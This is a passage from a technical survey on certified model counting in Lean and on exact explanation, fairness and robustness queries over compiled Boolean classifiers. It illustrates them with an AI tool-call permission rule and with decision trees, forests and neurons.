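CPOG's verified checker confirms a count for a formula that it reads from a file. *count-catcher* turns the certificate into a Lean theorem, which states that a formula defined in Lean has exactly N satisfying assignments. Other Lean proofs can then use the count. For example, Fichte and Szeider combined 737 certified counts to prove that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8. The certificates took up 7.9 terabytes, and checking them in Lean took 90 hours.

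They also tested the tool on 180 formulas from the 2022 Model Counting Competition:

| Stage | Formulas that failed | Formulas left |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling with D4 | 57 | 123 |
| Generating the certificate | 26 | 97 |
| Checking in Lean | 1 | 96 |

The largest certificate that passed was 33.9 GB, and the one that failed in Lean, at 126.9 GB, ran out of time. Giving the generator 10,000 seconds instead of 4,000 raised the number of theorems to 104, so generating certificates is a tighter limit than checking them.

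The three checks (forward, reverse and validity) took about a quarter of the time of CPOG's verified checker. Part of the gain comes from a shorter forward proof, and much of the rest from a faster reverse check, in which *count-catcher* works out which of the formula's clauses each node implies. An AND gate implies a clause if at least one input does, and an OR gate implies it if all inputs do. In the tool-call circuit, A implies both clauses. N3 implies clause 1 through R and clause 2 through N2, so the root implies both. The program handles 63 clauses at once by giving each a bit in a machine word. For certificates under 10 MB, however, Lean takes so long to start that the whole process is far slower than CPOG's checker.

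The comparison also exposed mistakes in the existing checkers. CPOG comes with a fast checker, written in C and not formally verified, that reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates. In one case it reported 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 when the correct count was 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The first 13 digits agree, so checking whether the number looked plausible would not have caught the error. The checker was wrong because it sometimes discarded the remainder of a division when computing with fractions. Changing one line fixed it.

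CPOG's verified checker gave the correct count every time, but its correctness proof relied on two unproved lemmas in a software library. Fichte and Szeider supplied proofs that avoid these lemmas, without changing the program.

### Certificates for approximate counts

An approximate counter such as ApproxMC is harder to certify, because even a correct run has a small chance of giving a bad estimate. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove once that the method meets its accuracy guarantee. Each run then produces a certificate that it followed the method.

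A checker can easily confirm each satisfying assignment that ApproxMC lists, but the checker also needs a proof that no other satisfying assignments meet the random constraints. The number of proofs depends on the accepted risk of a bad estimate, not on the number of variables. The checker fully certified 84.7% of the runs that produced a certificate, given the same time and memory limits as the counter. The work also uncovered a bug in the underlying solver and a slight bias in how ApproxMC drew its random bits.

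The guarantee holds only if the bits are really random. A company that could choose the bits could try many sets and submit the one with the most favorable estimate. It would be safer for the auditor to supply the bits after the company has committed to a formula.

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to networks whose neurons take only two values. Their solver treats each neuron as a single constraint, whereas translating a few hundred neurons into clauses can produce millions of variables and clauses. They certified 86% of the approximate counts in their tests, compared with 4% for the best earlier method.

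### What remains trusted

A certificate reduces the amount of software that an auditor must trust, but doesn't eliminate it. An auditor using *count-catcher* must still trust Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, as well as Lean's compiler and runtime. The kernel is too slow to check large certificates by itself, so Lean runs the checker as compiled code and accepts its result as an axiom. On one tiny example, the kernel took 24 seconds and the compiled code took 16 milliseconds. CPOG's verified checker also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime.

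*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a text-handling function in Lean that behaved differently in compiled code than in its logical definition. The firm used this discrepancy to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one short file. The flaw affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, including the one that Fichte and Szeider used. This does not mean their counts are wrong, but someone who wanted to mislead an auditor could have exploited such a flaw.

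The kernel has also had bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe two, both fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the second bug. A second checker therefore protects against some kernel errors, but a checker that accepts the same axioms does not protect against errors in compiled code. Auditors can also reduce the risk by writing the Lean file themselves and taking only the certificate data from the company.

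### The encoding lemma

Even a perfect checker can only verify claims about the formula, which may not match the intended rule. Suppose somebody copied clause 2 of the tool-call rule without the "not" in front of E, as A ∨ E ∨ ¬S. The new formula also has exactly 11 satisfying assignments, so a certificate for that count would pass every check. But the formula would permit unapproved, reversible calls that send sensitive data outside.

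An encoding lemma rules out this kind of mistake by establishing that the objects of interest correspond one-to-one to the formula's satisfying assignments. For Latin squares, the objects are grids with a short mathematical definition. The user has to prove the lemma. The definitions and proofs for Latin squares took 983 lines of Lean, including the lemmas for splitting the count into parts.

For a rule set, the lemma would start from a formal definition of what the deployed rule engine does with any combination of facts about a call. It would then state that the engine permits a combination exactly when the formula is true. If the formula uses extra variables for intermediate results, the lemma must also show that each permitted combination extends to exactly one satisfying assignment. The definition has to match the running code, including its behavior when two rules conflict or no rule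 applies. Proofs about software written by language models similarly depend on the specification matching what people want.

For a binarized neural network, the lemma would have to cover every neuron. Yang and colleagues define a neuron's output y as true exactly when

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0

where each input xᵢ is 0 or 1, each weight wᵢ is 1 or −1, and b is a whole number. With weights 1, −1 and 1 and b = −1, the neuron is on exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. The lemma would state that the formula's constraints give the same output as the deployed network on every input. The property also needs a definition. For robustness, it could be that flipping at most ε bits of a given input never changes the output. The satisfying assignments would then be the counterexamples, and a count of zero would prove the network robust around that input.

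These sums contain only whole numbers, so there is no rounding. Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. A lemma about such a network would have to describe the arithmetic of the machine that runs it, because a proof about real numbers might not hold for an input close to the decision boundary.

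## The questions an auditor can put to a compiled classifier

A count describes a whole rule, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know which facts settled that one decision and what would have changed it. Compiled forms can answer such questions exactly for any Boolean classifier, a function that accepts or rejects an input described by true-or-false facts. The tool-call rule, permit = A ∨ (R ∧ ¬(E ∧ S)), is a small Boolean classifier.

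The rule permits a call that a person has approved, that is reversible, and that handles sensitive data without sending it outside (A = 1, R = 1, E = 0, S = 1).

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an input that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are, and that stops doing so if any one of them is removed. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses this term for what earlier work called a prime-implicant explanation. The example call has two sufficient reasons, {A = 1} and {R = 1, E = 0}. Approval alone guarantees permission, and so does being both reversible and internal. Neither set includes the fact that the data are sensitive.

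To check whether a set of facts fixes a positive decision, a program sets those variables and tests whether the remaining function is valid. This is coNP-complete on an arbitrary circuit, since with no facts set it is the validity problem, but it takes polynomial time on a d-DNNF. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, use this test to find a sufficient reason greedily. The program starts with all the facts and tries dropping each in turn, leaving a fact out only if the remaining facts still fix the decision. For a negative decision, the program instead tests whether the remaining function is unsatisfiable.

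On the example call, in the order A, R, E, S, the program drops A, because a reversible internal call passes anyway. It keeps R and E, because if it dropped either one, an unapproved call could be blocked. It then drops S, leaving {R = 1, E = 0}. In the reverse order, it drops S, E and R and ends with {A = 1}. Whoever picks the order therefore decides which reason people see. A college that admitted an applicant both for her exam result and for her rich hometown could publish only the exam result.

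An auditor may want all the sufficient reasons, but there can be exponentially many. Huang and colleagues list them one by one, querying a satisfiability solver once for each. The same procedure produces contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of facts whose change could reverse the decision. For the example call, these are {A, R} and {A, E}. Each contains at least one fact from every sufficient reason, because any sufficient reason left intact would keep the decision the same.

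### Complete and necessary reasons

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the OR of all its sufficient reasons. For the example call it is A ∨ (R ∧ ¬E). They compute it from a decision-DNNF in linear time, however many sufficient reasons there are, in two steps:

1. Consensus. To every branch "if x then f, else g", the program adds a third option, "f and g". This doesn't change the function, because if f and g both hold, the value of x makes no difference.
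2. Filtering. The program replaces every literal that is false for the input with the constant 0.

The tool-call circuit has two branches, one on A and one on E. Consensus adds "R and the E branch" to the A branch and ¬S to the E branch. Filtering then deletes ¬A, E and ¬S, which are all false for this call, and leaves A ∨ (R ∧ ¬E). Without the consensus step, filtering would have left only A, because R and ¬E appear in the original circuit only in conjunction with ¬A.

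The resulting circuit is monotone, meaning that each variable is either always negated or never negated, but it need not be decomposable or deterministic. Parts of the circuit that share variables cannot contradict each other, so checking satisfiability or validity takes linear time. For a blocked call, the program requires a decision-DNNF of the negated rule. This is easy to get from a BDD, but other decision-DNNFs may require a second compilation.

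A fact is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason. The example call has no necessary facts. If we change it to an unapproved call that sends the data outside (A = 0, R = 1, E = 1, S = 1), the rule blocks it. The only sufficient reason is then {A = 0, E = 1, S = 1}, so all three of those facts are necessary. An auditor can find necessary facts without compiling the classifier, by flipping one fact at a time and rerunning it. If the decision changes, the fact is necessary. Otherwise, the other facts fix the decision by themselves, so some sufficient reason leaves this one out.

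However, flipping several necessary facts at once may not change the decision. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a function that is true when Z holds and X and Y are equal. If all three are true, each is necessary, but flipping X and Y together leaves the output true for a different reason, since X and Y are now both false.

An auditor can also use the complete reason to check statements of the form "the decision would be the same even if this fact were different, because of these other facts". The example call would pass even without approval, because it is reversible and sends nothing outside. A program checks this by flipping A, computing the new complete reason and confirming that it is R ∧ ¬E.

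### Decisions that depend on a protected feature

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. One of their examples is a college that admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown:

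admit = G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R)

Here E stands for the exam and R for the hometown, and the protected features are M and R. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. His admission has two sufficient reasons, {G, M} and {G, R}, and both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. An auditor who changed one protected feature at a time would miss this, because Bob would still be admitted if he were a woman or if he came from a poor hometown. He would be rejected if both were changed.

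On an arbitrary circuit, deciding whether a decision is biased is NP-complete, because any combination of protected features might reverse it. Given the complete reason, a program can test for bias in linear time by replacing every unprotected literal with 1 and checking whether the result is valid. A valid result means that some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, so the decision is unbiased. For Bob, the result is M ∨ R, which is not valid, so the decision is biased.

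An unbiased decision can still reveal a biased classifier. Lisa has good grades (G), passed the exam (E) and comes from a rich hometown (R), and the sufficient reasons for her admission are {G, E} and {G, R}. Her admission is unbiased because the first reason contains no protected feature. But the second contains R, which is protected, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that a protected feature in any sufficient reason means the classifier makes a biased decision about some other input. Bias is easy to see in a BDD, because the classifier is biased exactly when some node tests a protected feature.

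The search must find every such reason. Some earlier algorithms computed only enough prime implicants to cover the function, which can leave out a valid reason. For (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) with all three variables true, they may report {X, Z} and miss {X, Y}. If Z is protected, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the decision is biased.

### Group fairness as a ratio of counts

A biased decision concerns one person, while group fairness compares acceptance rates between groups. One common measure divides one group's rate by another's. Computing this ratio is #P-hard on an arbitrary circuit, but on a d-DNNF it takes only two weighted counts. The program sets the group variable to each of its values in turn, counts, and divides. If every combination of facts is equally likely, the college admits 50% of men and 37.5% of women, a ratio of 0.75. If the two counts were approximate, each within 5%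 of the true value, the computed ratio could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.83.

Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020), in *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations*, use similar ratios for other questions, such as how common a feature is among the accepted inputs. A frequency of 1 means that the feature is mandatory. Among permitted tool calls, 7 of 11 settings are reversible, so reversibility is common but not mandatory. In another example, three small decision trees vote on whether a fruit is a grapefruit, a banana or an apple, given whether it is sweet, green and round. Of the eight possible inputs, one gets two labels and one gets none. One of the five inputs labeled banana or grapefruit gets both labels, while no input is labeled both apple and grapefruit. By this measure, grapefruits are more similar to bananas than to apples under the classifier, which a user would probably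 find suspicious.

A fairness ratio also depends on how the features relate to each other. Suppose a college admits exactly the applicants who have good grades and passed the exam, regardless of hometown. Half of all applicants have good grades, and grades are unrelated to hometown or exam results. The exam pass rate is 80% for applicants from rich hometowns and 50% for the rest, so the admission rates are 40% and 25%, a ratio of 0.625. A count that treated all features as independent would give a ratio of 1, because it would ignore the link between hometown and exam results. Under that assumption, the ratio can detect direct use of a protected feature but not the use of a stand-in for it.

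### Distance to the opposite decision

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) measures the robustness of a decision by the smallest number of facts that must change to reverse it. Deciding whether this number exceeds a given threshold is coNP-complete on an arbitrary circuit. One pass over a BDD, from the terminals upward, computes the number in linear time. For a permitted input, the pass computes the fewest changes needed to get from each node to the terminal 0. Following the edge that matches the input requires no change, and following the other edge requires one.

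For the example call, the costs in the four-node diagram are:

| Node | Edge that matches the call | Other edge | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | to 0: 0 | to 1: impossible | 0 |
| E | to 1: impossible | to S: 1 + 0 | 1 |
| R | to E: 1 | to 0: 1 + 0 | 1 |
| A | to 1: impossible | to R: 1 + 1 | 2 |

The distance is 2, which is also the size of the two contrastive explanations. An auditor who thinks some facts are easier to falsify than others can give each fact its own weight instead of 1. For a blocked call, a plain DNNF of the rule is enough to find the nearest permitted setting, since the program can add weights at AND gates and take the minimum at OR gates.

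The average distance over all inputs measures the robustness of the classifier as a whole. It is harder to compute. Shi and colleagues prove that even the part that covers positive decisions is PP-hard. Their algorithm works in layers. The first layer, h₁, is the classifier itself. The next, h₂, contains the inputs that stay in h₁ after any single flip:

h₂ = the AND, over all variables x, of (h₁ with x true) ∧ (h₁ with x false)

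The program builds h₃ from h₂ in the same way and continues until a layer is empty. Inputs in h₂ but not h₃ are at distance exactly 2. For the tool-call rule, h₁ has 11 settings, h₂ has 3 and h₃ has none, so 8 permitted settings are at distance 1 and 3 are at distance 2. Running the algorithm on the negated rule shows that all 5 blocked settings are at distance 1, since granting approval would unblock each one. The average distance is (8 + 6 + 5) / 16 = 19/16.

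SDDs support all the steps, but each layer requires many successive AND operations, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge can take exponential time. A small SDD therefore makes it easy to find the distance of one input, but not necessarily the average distance.

### Monotonicity and irrelevant features

A classifier is monotone in a feature if switching that feature on never turns an acceptance into a rejection. An auditor might want to confirm that approval never causes a block, or that a higher income never causes a loan to be refused. The classifier is monotone in x exactly when the function with x false implies the function with x true. Checking this is coNP-complete on an arbitrary circuit.

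To check that f is monotone increasing in x with a BDD or SDD, a program computes (f with x false) ∧ ¬(f with x true) and tests that the result is unsatisfiable. A structured d-DNNF also works, using the comparison of counts described earlier. The tool-call rule is increasing in A and R and decreasing in E and S, so switching on E or S can turn a permission into a block but never the reverse.

A feature is irrelevant to the whole classifier if setting it to true and setting it to false give the same function. Audemard and colleagues suggest checking this for features that should have no influence. The check requires an equivalence test, which is fast on BDDs. For d-DNNFs, an auditor can use the randomized test with random weights instead.

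### Shapley scores

Many explanation tools report a number for each feature instead of a set of facts. The best known, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. Here the players are the facts about one input. For a set T of facts, let v(T) be the probability of acceptance when those facts are known and the others are random. With n features, the score of fact x is the sum, over all sets T that do not contain x, of

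|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × (v(T with x added) − v(T))

Equivalently, if we reveal the facts in random order, the score of x is the average change in the probability of acceptance when we reveal x. The scores add up to the actual decision (1 or 0) minus the overall acceptance rate.

Computing these scores directly takes 2ⁿ values of v. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic, decomposable circuits under a product distribution, meaning that the features are independent. The weight in the formula depends only on the size of T, so the algorithm needs only the sum of v over the sets of each size, which is n + 1 numbers instead of 2ⁿ.

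The program computes these sums gate by gate, keeping a list with one sum for each number of fixed facts. A variable's list has two entries, its probability when it is not fixed and its actual value when it is. At a deterministic, smooth OR gate, the program adds the two inputs' lists entry by entry. At a decomposable AND gate, it multiplies the lists like polynomials. For example, to get the sum for two fixed facts, it multiplies the left input's sum for 0 fixed facts by the right input's sum for 2, does the same for 1 and 1 and for 2 and 0, and adds the three products.

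To score A in the example call, the program compares the rule when A is true with the rule when A is false. The probabilities are the same as before: 0.1 for A, 0.8 for R, 0.3 for E and 0.2 for S.

| Part of the circuit | No facts fixed | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.8 | 1 | | |
| ¬E, with S free | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1 | |
| E ∧ ¬S | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | |
| Either of these | 0.94 | 1.7 | 1 | |
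| Rule with A false (R and either of these) | 0.752 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Rule with A true | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The differences between the last two rows are 0.248, 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The program multiplies them by the weights 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 and adds the results to get 0.162. It then multiplies this sum by 0.9, the gap between A's actual value and its probability, to get a score of 0.1458. The time to compute each feature's score grows with the size of the circuit times n², so a circuit with 100,000 connections and 100 features takes on the order of a billion steps per score.

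Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues reached a more general result at about the same time in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020). For independent features, computing the scores and computing the acceptance rate are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. The rate follows easily from the scores, because they add up to the decision minus the rate. To get the scores from the rate, they compute the rate under n + 1 slightly different sets of probabilities and solve a system of linear equations for the sums by size. SHAP scores are therefore tractable wherever weighted counting is, including on BDDs, SDDs and CNF formulas of bounded treewidth. They are #P-hard for logistic regression models that output probabilities and for neural networks with sigmoid activations.

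Arenas and colleagues show that computing the scores becomes #P-hard if either circuit condition is dropped. A list of conditions, any of which is enough for acceptance, is decomposable but usually not deterministic. Efficient programs can approximate the number of inputs that such a list accepts. But under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient program can approximate its SHAP scores to within a chosen factor, or even reliably determine which of two features has the higher score.

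Independence matters just as much, because the rule for AND gates works only when facts fixed on one side carry no information about the other. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the scores becomes NP-hard under naive Bayes, one of the simplest distributions with dependent features, even for a function that just returns one of its inputs. It is #P-hard when the distribution is a table of past cases, although computing the acceptance rate then takes only one pass through the table. So an algorithm published for decision trees in 2020 cannot be modified to give exact scores on such data in polynomial time, unless these hard problems can also be solved in polynomial time.

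The table collects the results so far.

| Question | On an arbitrary circuit | Form that makes it easy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a set of facts fix the decision? | coNP-complete | d-DNNF | Fix the facts, test validity or unsatisfiability |
| Which facts are necessary? | Easy | None needed | Flip each fact |
| What is the complete reason? | Hard | Decision-DNNF | Consensus, then filtering |
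| Is this decision biased? | NP-complete | Decision-DNNF | Validity test on the complete reason |
| How do two groups' acceptance rates compare? | #P-hard | d-DNNF | Two weighted counts |
| How far is the nearest opposite decision? | coNP-complete | BDD | One pass for the lowest cost |
| What is the average distance? | PP-hard | SDD, without a guarantee | Build layers and count |
| Is the classifier monotone in a feature? | coNP-complete | BDD, SDD or structured d-DNNF | Implication test |
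| What are the SHAP scores? | #P-hard | d-DNNF, with independent features | Sums by size of set |

### Are exact Shapley scores good explanations?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that SHAP scores can mislead even when a program computes them exactly. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature, in their view, should get a score of zero and should never outrank a relevant one. The example call violates both requirements:

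| Fact | In a sufficient reason? | Score, earlier probabilities | Score, all settings equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | Yes | 0.1458 | 0.182 |
| R = 1 | Yes | 0.0828 | 0.099 |
| E = 0 | Yes | 0.0558 | 0.057 |
| S = 1 | No | −0.0612 | −0.026 |

With the earlier probabilities, S has a larger absolute score than E, although S is in no sufficient reason and E is in one. If all settings are equally likely, E has the larger absolute score. Their ranking depends on the assumed probabilities, while the sufficient reasons are the same in both columns.

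Such cases also occur in larger functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of variables from four up, there is a function for which a relevant feature has a score of exactly zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero score. A relevant feature can score zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to regression and to differentiable models, and adds that the SHAP software only approximates the scores, which makes the problem worse.

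A defender of SHAP could reply that the two methods are meant for different questions. If someone doesn't yet know whether the call is approved or internal, learning that the data are sensitive makes a block more likely, so S gets a negative score. That may help a person who wants to understand how the rule generally treats sensitive data, but it doesn't explain why this call passed, which is how people usually read SHAP scores. The objection to SHAP therefore seems right about how people use the scores, even though the scores are correct by SHAP's own definition.

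Another response is to keep the Shapley formula but change the value function v. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests that other measures derived from the Shapley value could avoid the drawbacks of SHAP, and the critics have worked on corrections in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). One natural choice is to let v(T) be 1 if the facts in T fix the decision and 0 otherwise. In the example call, A then scores 2/3, R and E score 1/6 each, and S scores 0. These scores don't depend on any distribution, but they can be harder to compute because the program has to count the sets that satisfy the complete reason. The circuit for the complete reason is usually not deterministic, so it may need to be compiled again.

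### Which inputs should count?

Some of these answers hold for any distribution of inputs. If no permitted call breaks a requirement, that remains true however often each kind of call occurs, even if an attacker chooses the calls. Acceptance rates, fairness ratios, average distances and SHAP scores depend on the distribution. The simplest choice is to treat every setting as equally likely, but this gives inputs that never occur as much weight as those that do.

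Suppose that in practice nobody can undo an external transfer, so R and E are never both true. This leaves 12 of the 16 settings, and the rule permits 8 of them. It is now equivalent to A ∨ R, so the sensitivity of the data never affects the decision. The sufficient reason {R = 1, E = 0} shrinks to {R = 1}, because a reversible call is always internal. The original reason still guarantees the decision, but E = 0 is redundant. Findings that rest on a counterexample, such as a biased decision, can disappear if the counterexample is an impossible input.

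An auditor who can state the restriction as a rule can compile it too. Here the rule is the single clause ¬R ∨ ¬E. A program can combine its BDD with the classifier's to limit every query to realistic inputs. Probabilities are harder. The auditor can estimate a separate probability for each feature from logs, but this ignores the dependence between features. A full joint distribution would include that dependence, but it is itself a model that somebody has to build and check. The logs could serve as the distribution, but they omit every combination that hasn't happened yet. The auditor could then also calculate simple rates without compiling, by running the classifier on each logged case.

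For images, nobody can write down a rule that separates realistic inputs from the rest. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study the use of a second classifier, trained to recognize realistic inputs, instead of a rule. A set of facts then counts as sufficient if it fixes the decision on every input that the second classifier accepts. They prove that explaining the pair is at least as hard as explaining the second classifier, which can remove the advantage of a simple model. For example, finding a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but it becomes NP-hard if the second classifier is a neural network. They also point out that modeling which inputs are realistic is often harder than the original task. Telling a handwritten 0 from a 1 is easy compared with deciding whether an arbitrary grid of pixels is a handwritten digit.

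## Compiling trained classifiers, from decision trees to small neural networks

The queries in the last section all require a compiled classifier. How hard a classifier is to compile depends on how it combines evidence. A decision tree follows a single path of tests and needs hardly any compiling. Naive Bayes classifiers, random forests and single neurons are harder to compile because they add up evidence from many features. A neural network feeds the results of such sums into further sums, and exact compilation has so far worked only for small networks.

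### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one input at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If the tests are yes-or-no and no path repeats one, the tree is already a decision-DNNF. With n inputs, a leaf at depth d covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the 2ⁿ settings, so a program can count the settings that lead to an answer by adding up the settings covered by that answer's leaves. The tool-call rule, written as a tree that tests A, R, E and S in turn, has "permit" leaves at depths 1, 3 and 4, which cover 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 settings.

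Real decision trees often test numbers, such as an applicant's age. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) follows the usual practice of cutting each numeric feature into intervals at the trees' thresholds. A tree that compares age with 40 and 55 needs three intervals. If each threshold had its own yes-or-no variable instead, a count would include the impossible combination of an age below 40 and above 55, as in the earlier example of payment amounts.

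Decision trees are easy to analyze but can be very large. To decide whether at least half of 40 features are true, a tree must test at least 20 features on every path, so it has more than a million leaves. After each test, a BDD can merge all the paths with the same number of true features, so it needs only about 420 nodes.

### Naive Bayes and Bayesian networks

A naive Bayes classifier starts from the prior odds of a class, multiplies them by one factor for each feature, and accepts if the result reaches a threshold. It assumes the features are independent within each class. Suppose a filter for malicious tool calls starts from odds of 1 to 4 that a call is malicious and checks for three warning signs. Each sign multiplies the odds by 4 if it is present and halves them if it is absent. With two signs present the odds are 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 2, and with one they are 1/4. If the threshold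 is even odds, the filter flags a call exactly when at least two of the three signs are present.

Chan and Darwiche published an algorithm in 2003 that compiles any such classifier with n yes-or-no features into a BDD with on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) explains this bound. After the classifier has read k features, there are at most 2ᵏ different running products. The remaining n − k features can multiply the product by at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different amounts, so the running products fall into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 groups, where all products in a group lead to the same decision whatever follows. The number of nodes at each level cannot exceed the smaller of these two limits, which is largest about halfway through the features. For 40 features, the bound is about 3 million nodes, while a full table would have about a trillion rows. For 256 features, a diagram as large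 as the bound would not fit on any computer, but actual diagrams are often far smaller.

In a general Bayesian network, the features can depend on one another, so the product no longer splits into one factor per feature. Shih's algorithm breaks the network into blocks of features that interact and reuses the diagram of any smaller classifier it has already compiled. These are some of the results:

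| Network | Features | Nodes in the BDD | Compile time |
|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts (printer faults) | 16 | 31 to 890 | 5 to 21 seconds |
| Andes (physics students' skills) | 24 | 47 to 5,454 | 3 to 8 hours |
| emdec6g | 27 | 122 | 11 seconds |
| emdec6g | 30 | 4,154 | 41 minutes |
| tcc4e | 38 | 22,508 | 25 hours |

The finished diagrams are small, and nearly all the computation goes into building them. Three extra features made emdec6g more than 200 times slower to compile because the largest block grew from 10 to 21. Queries on the finished diagrams can give answers that a technician could use. For one print job with seven of the 16 possible symptoms, Shih found that three observations were enough to conclude that the printer was offline, whatever the others showed: the printer icon was grayed out, the problem was repeatable and the graphics were not distorted.

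### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote. Each tree is easy to analyze by itself, but the trees share features, so their votes are not independent.

Ji and Darwiche turn the vote into a circuit with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators. Each comparator takes two circuits and outputs their OR and their AND, which are the larger and the smaller of two true-or-false values. A comparator therefore puts two votes in order, and the network sorts all of them, with the yes votes first. In a forest of 15 trees, the eighth output is true exactly when at least eight trees vote yes, which is the forest's decision. The network stays small, with 19 comparators for 8 trees and 1,471 for 128 in their construction.

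However, the AND gates in this circuit join trees that share features, so it is not decomposable. Ji and Darwiche then convert it into a decision graph, and this step can make the circuit very large. They acknowledge that satisfiability solvers can handle forests with more trees when the user wants only one explanation. But those solvers work on encodings with extra variables, and a program cannot read the complete reason for a decision directly from these encodings. The compiled form provides the complete reason, along with all the sufficient reasons and the shortest ways to reverse the decision.

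Another approach builds a diagram for each tree and adds up the votes with the combining algorithm for BDDs. The tool Forest GUMP, described in *Language-Driven Engineering An Interdisciplinary Software Development Paradigm* (2024), merges a whole forest into one multi-terminal diagram this way. For a forest trained on the classic iris dataset of flower measurements, the diagram has 12 nodes. Larger forests do not typically produce such compact diagrams. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) compared building a single diagram for the whole ensemble with translating the ensemble to CNF and running the exact counter Ganak. The single diagram was faster on small instances but scaled poorly as the ensembles grew, while the CNF translation scaled better. The paper also introduces an approximate counter, XCount, which scaled further than either and had negligible error on most of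 the instances where exact counts were available for comparison.

In a boosted tree model, the votes have weights. Some training programs give each tree a weight, while others, including the widely used XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, put a separate number on every leaf. A tree with weight 5 is equivalent to five identical trees with one vote each, so boosted trees with small whole-number weights are no harder to represent than forests. Copying trees becomes impractical when the weights have many digits.

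### Which models translate into which

*On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) compares eleven kinds of classifier and formula, and shows when every instance of one kind has an equivalent in another that is at most polynomially larger. The table gives the results that matter most for compilation.

| From | To | Always compact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
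| Random forest | Decision tree | No | Majority vote over n features |
| Random forest | DNNF | No | Forests can express any CNF formula |
| DNNF | Boosted trees | No | Odd-or-even function |
| Boosted trees | Random forest | No | Weights with many digits |
| Boosted trees | Binarized neural network | Yes | Neurons can act as AND and OR gates |
| Binarized neural network | Boosted trees | No | Odd-or-even function |

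Forests are hard to compile because any CNF can be written as a forest. The tool-call rule has the clauses A ∨ R and A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S, and each can be written as a small decision tree. If we add a third tree that always votes no, the majority vote is yes exactly when both clause trees vote yes, so this forest of three trees computes the rule. In the same way, a CNF with m clauses becomes a forest of m clause trees and m − 1 trees that always vote no. Counting the inputs that a forest accepts is therefore as hard as model counting, and some forests have no compact DNNF.

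The "yes" entries are useful because an explanation program written for one kind of model then works for another. Hardness carries over too, so nine standard explanation and verification queries that are NP-hard for random forests are also NP-hard for boosted trees and neural networks. These are worst-case results, and a forest trained on real data may compile much more easily than one built to encode a hard formula.

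### Compiling one neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With a step activation, it outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a neuron with true-or-false inputs computes a Boolean function. Naive Bayes classifiers have the same form, because taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum.

The example in Shi and colleagues has the inputs A, B and C, with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and threshold 0.52. On true-or-false inputs it behaves exactly like the simpler neuron

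A + B − C ≥ 1

If C is false, the neuron is on when at least one of A and B is true, which gives 3 inputs. If C is true, it is on only when both A and B are true, which gives 1. The neuron is therefore on for 4 of the 8 inputs.

To compile it, a program reads the inputs in order and keeps track of the running sum. Two partial settings with the same running sum need the same remaining inputs to reach the threshold, so they can share a node. After A and B, the sum is 0, 1 or 2. At 0 the neuron stays off whatever C is, and at 2 it is on whatever C is, so only a sum of 1 requires a test of C. The diagram has four decision nodes:

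| Node | If true, go to | If false, go to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, with sum 1 | B, with sum 0 |
| B, with sum 1 | 1 | C |
| B, with sum 0 | C | 0 |
| C, with sum 1 | 0 | 1 |

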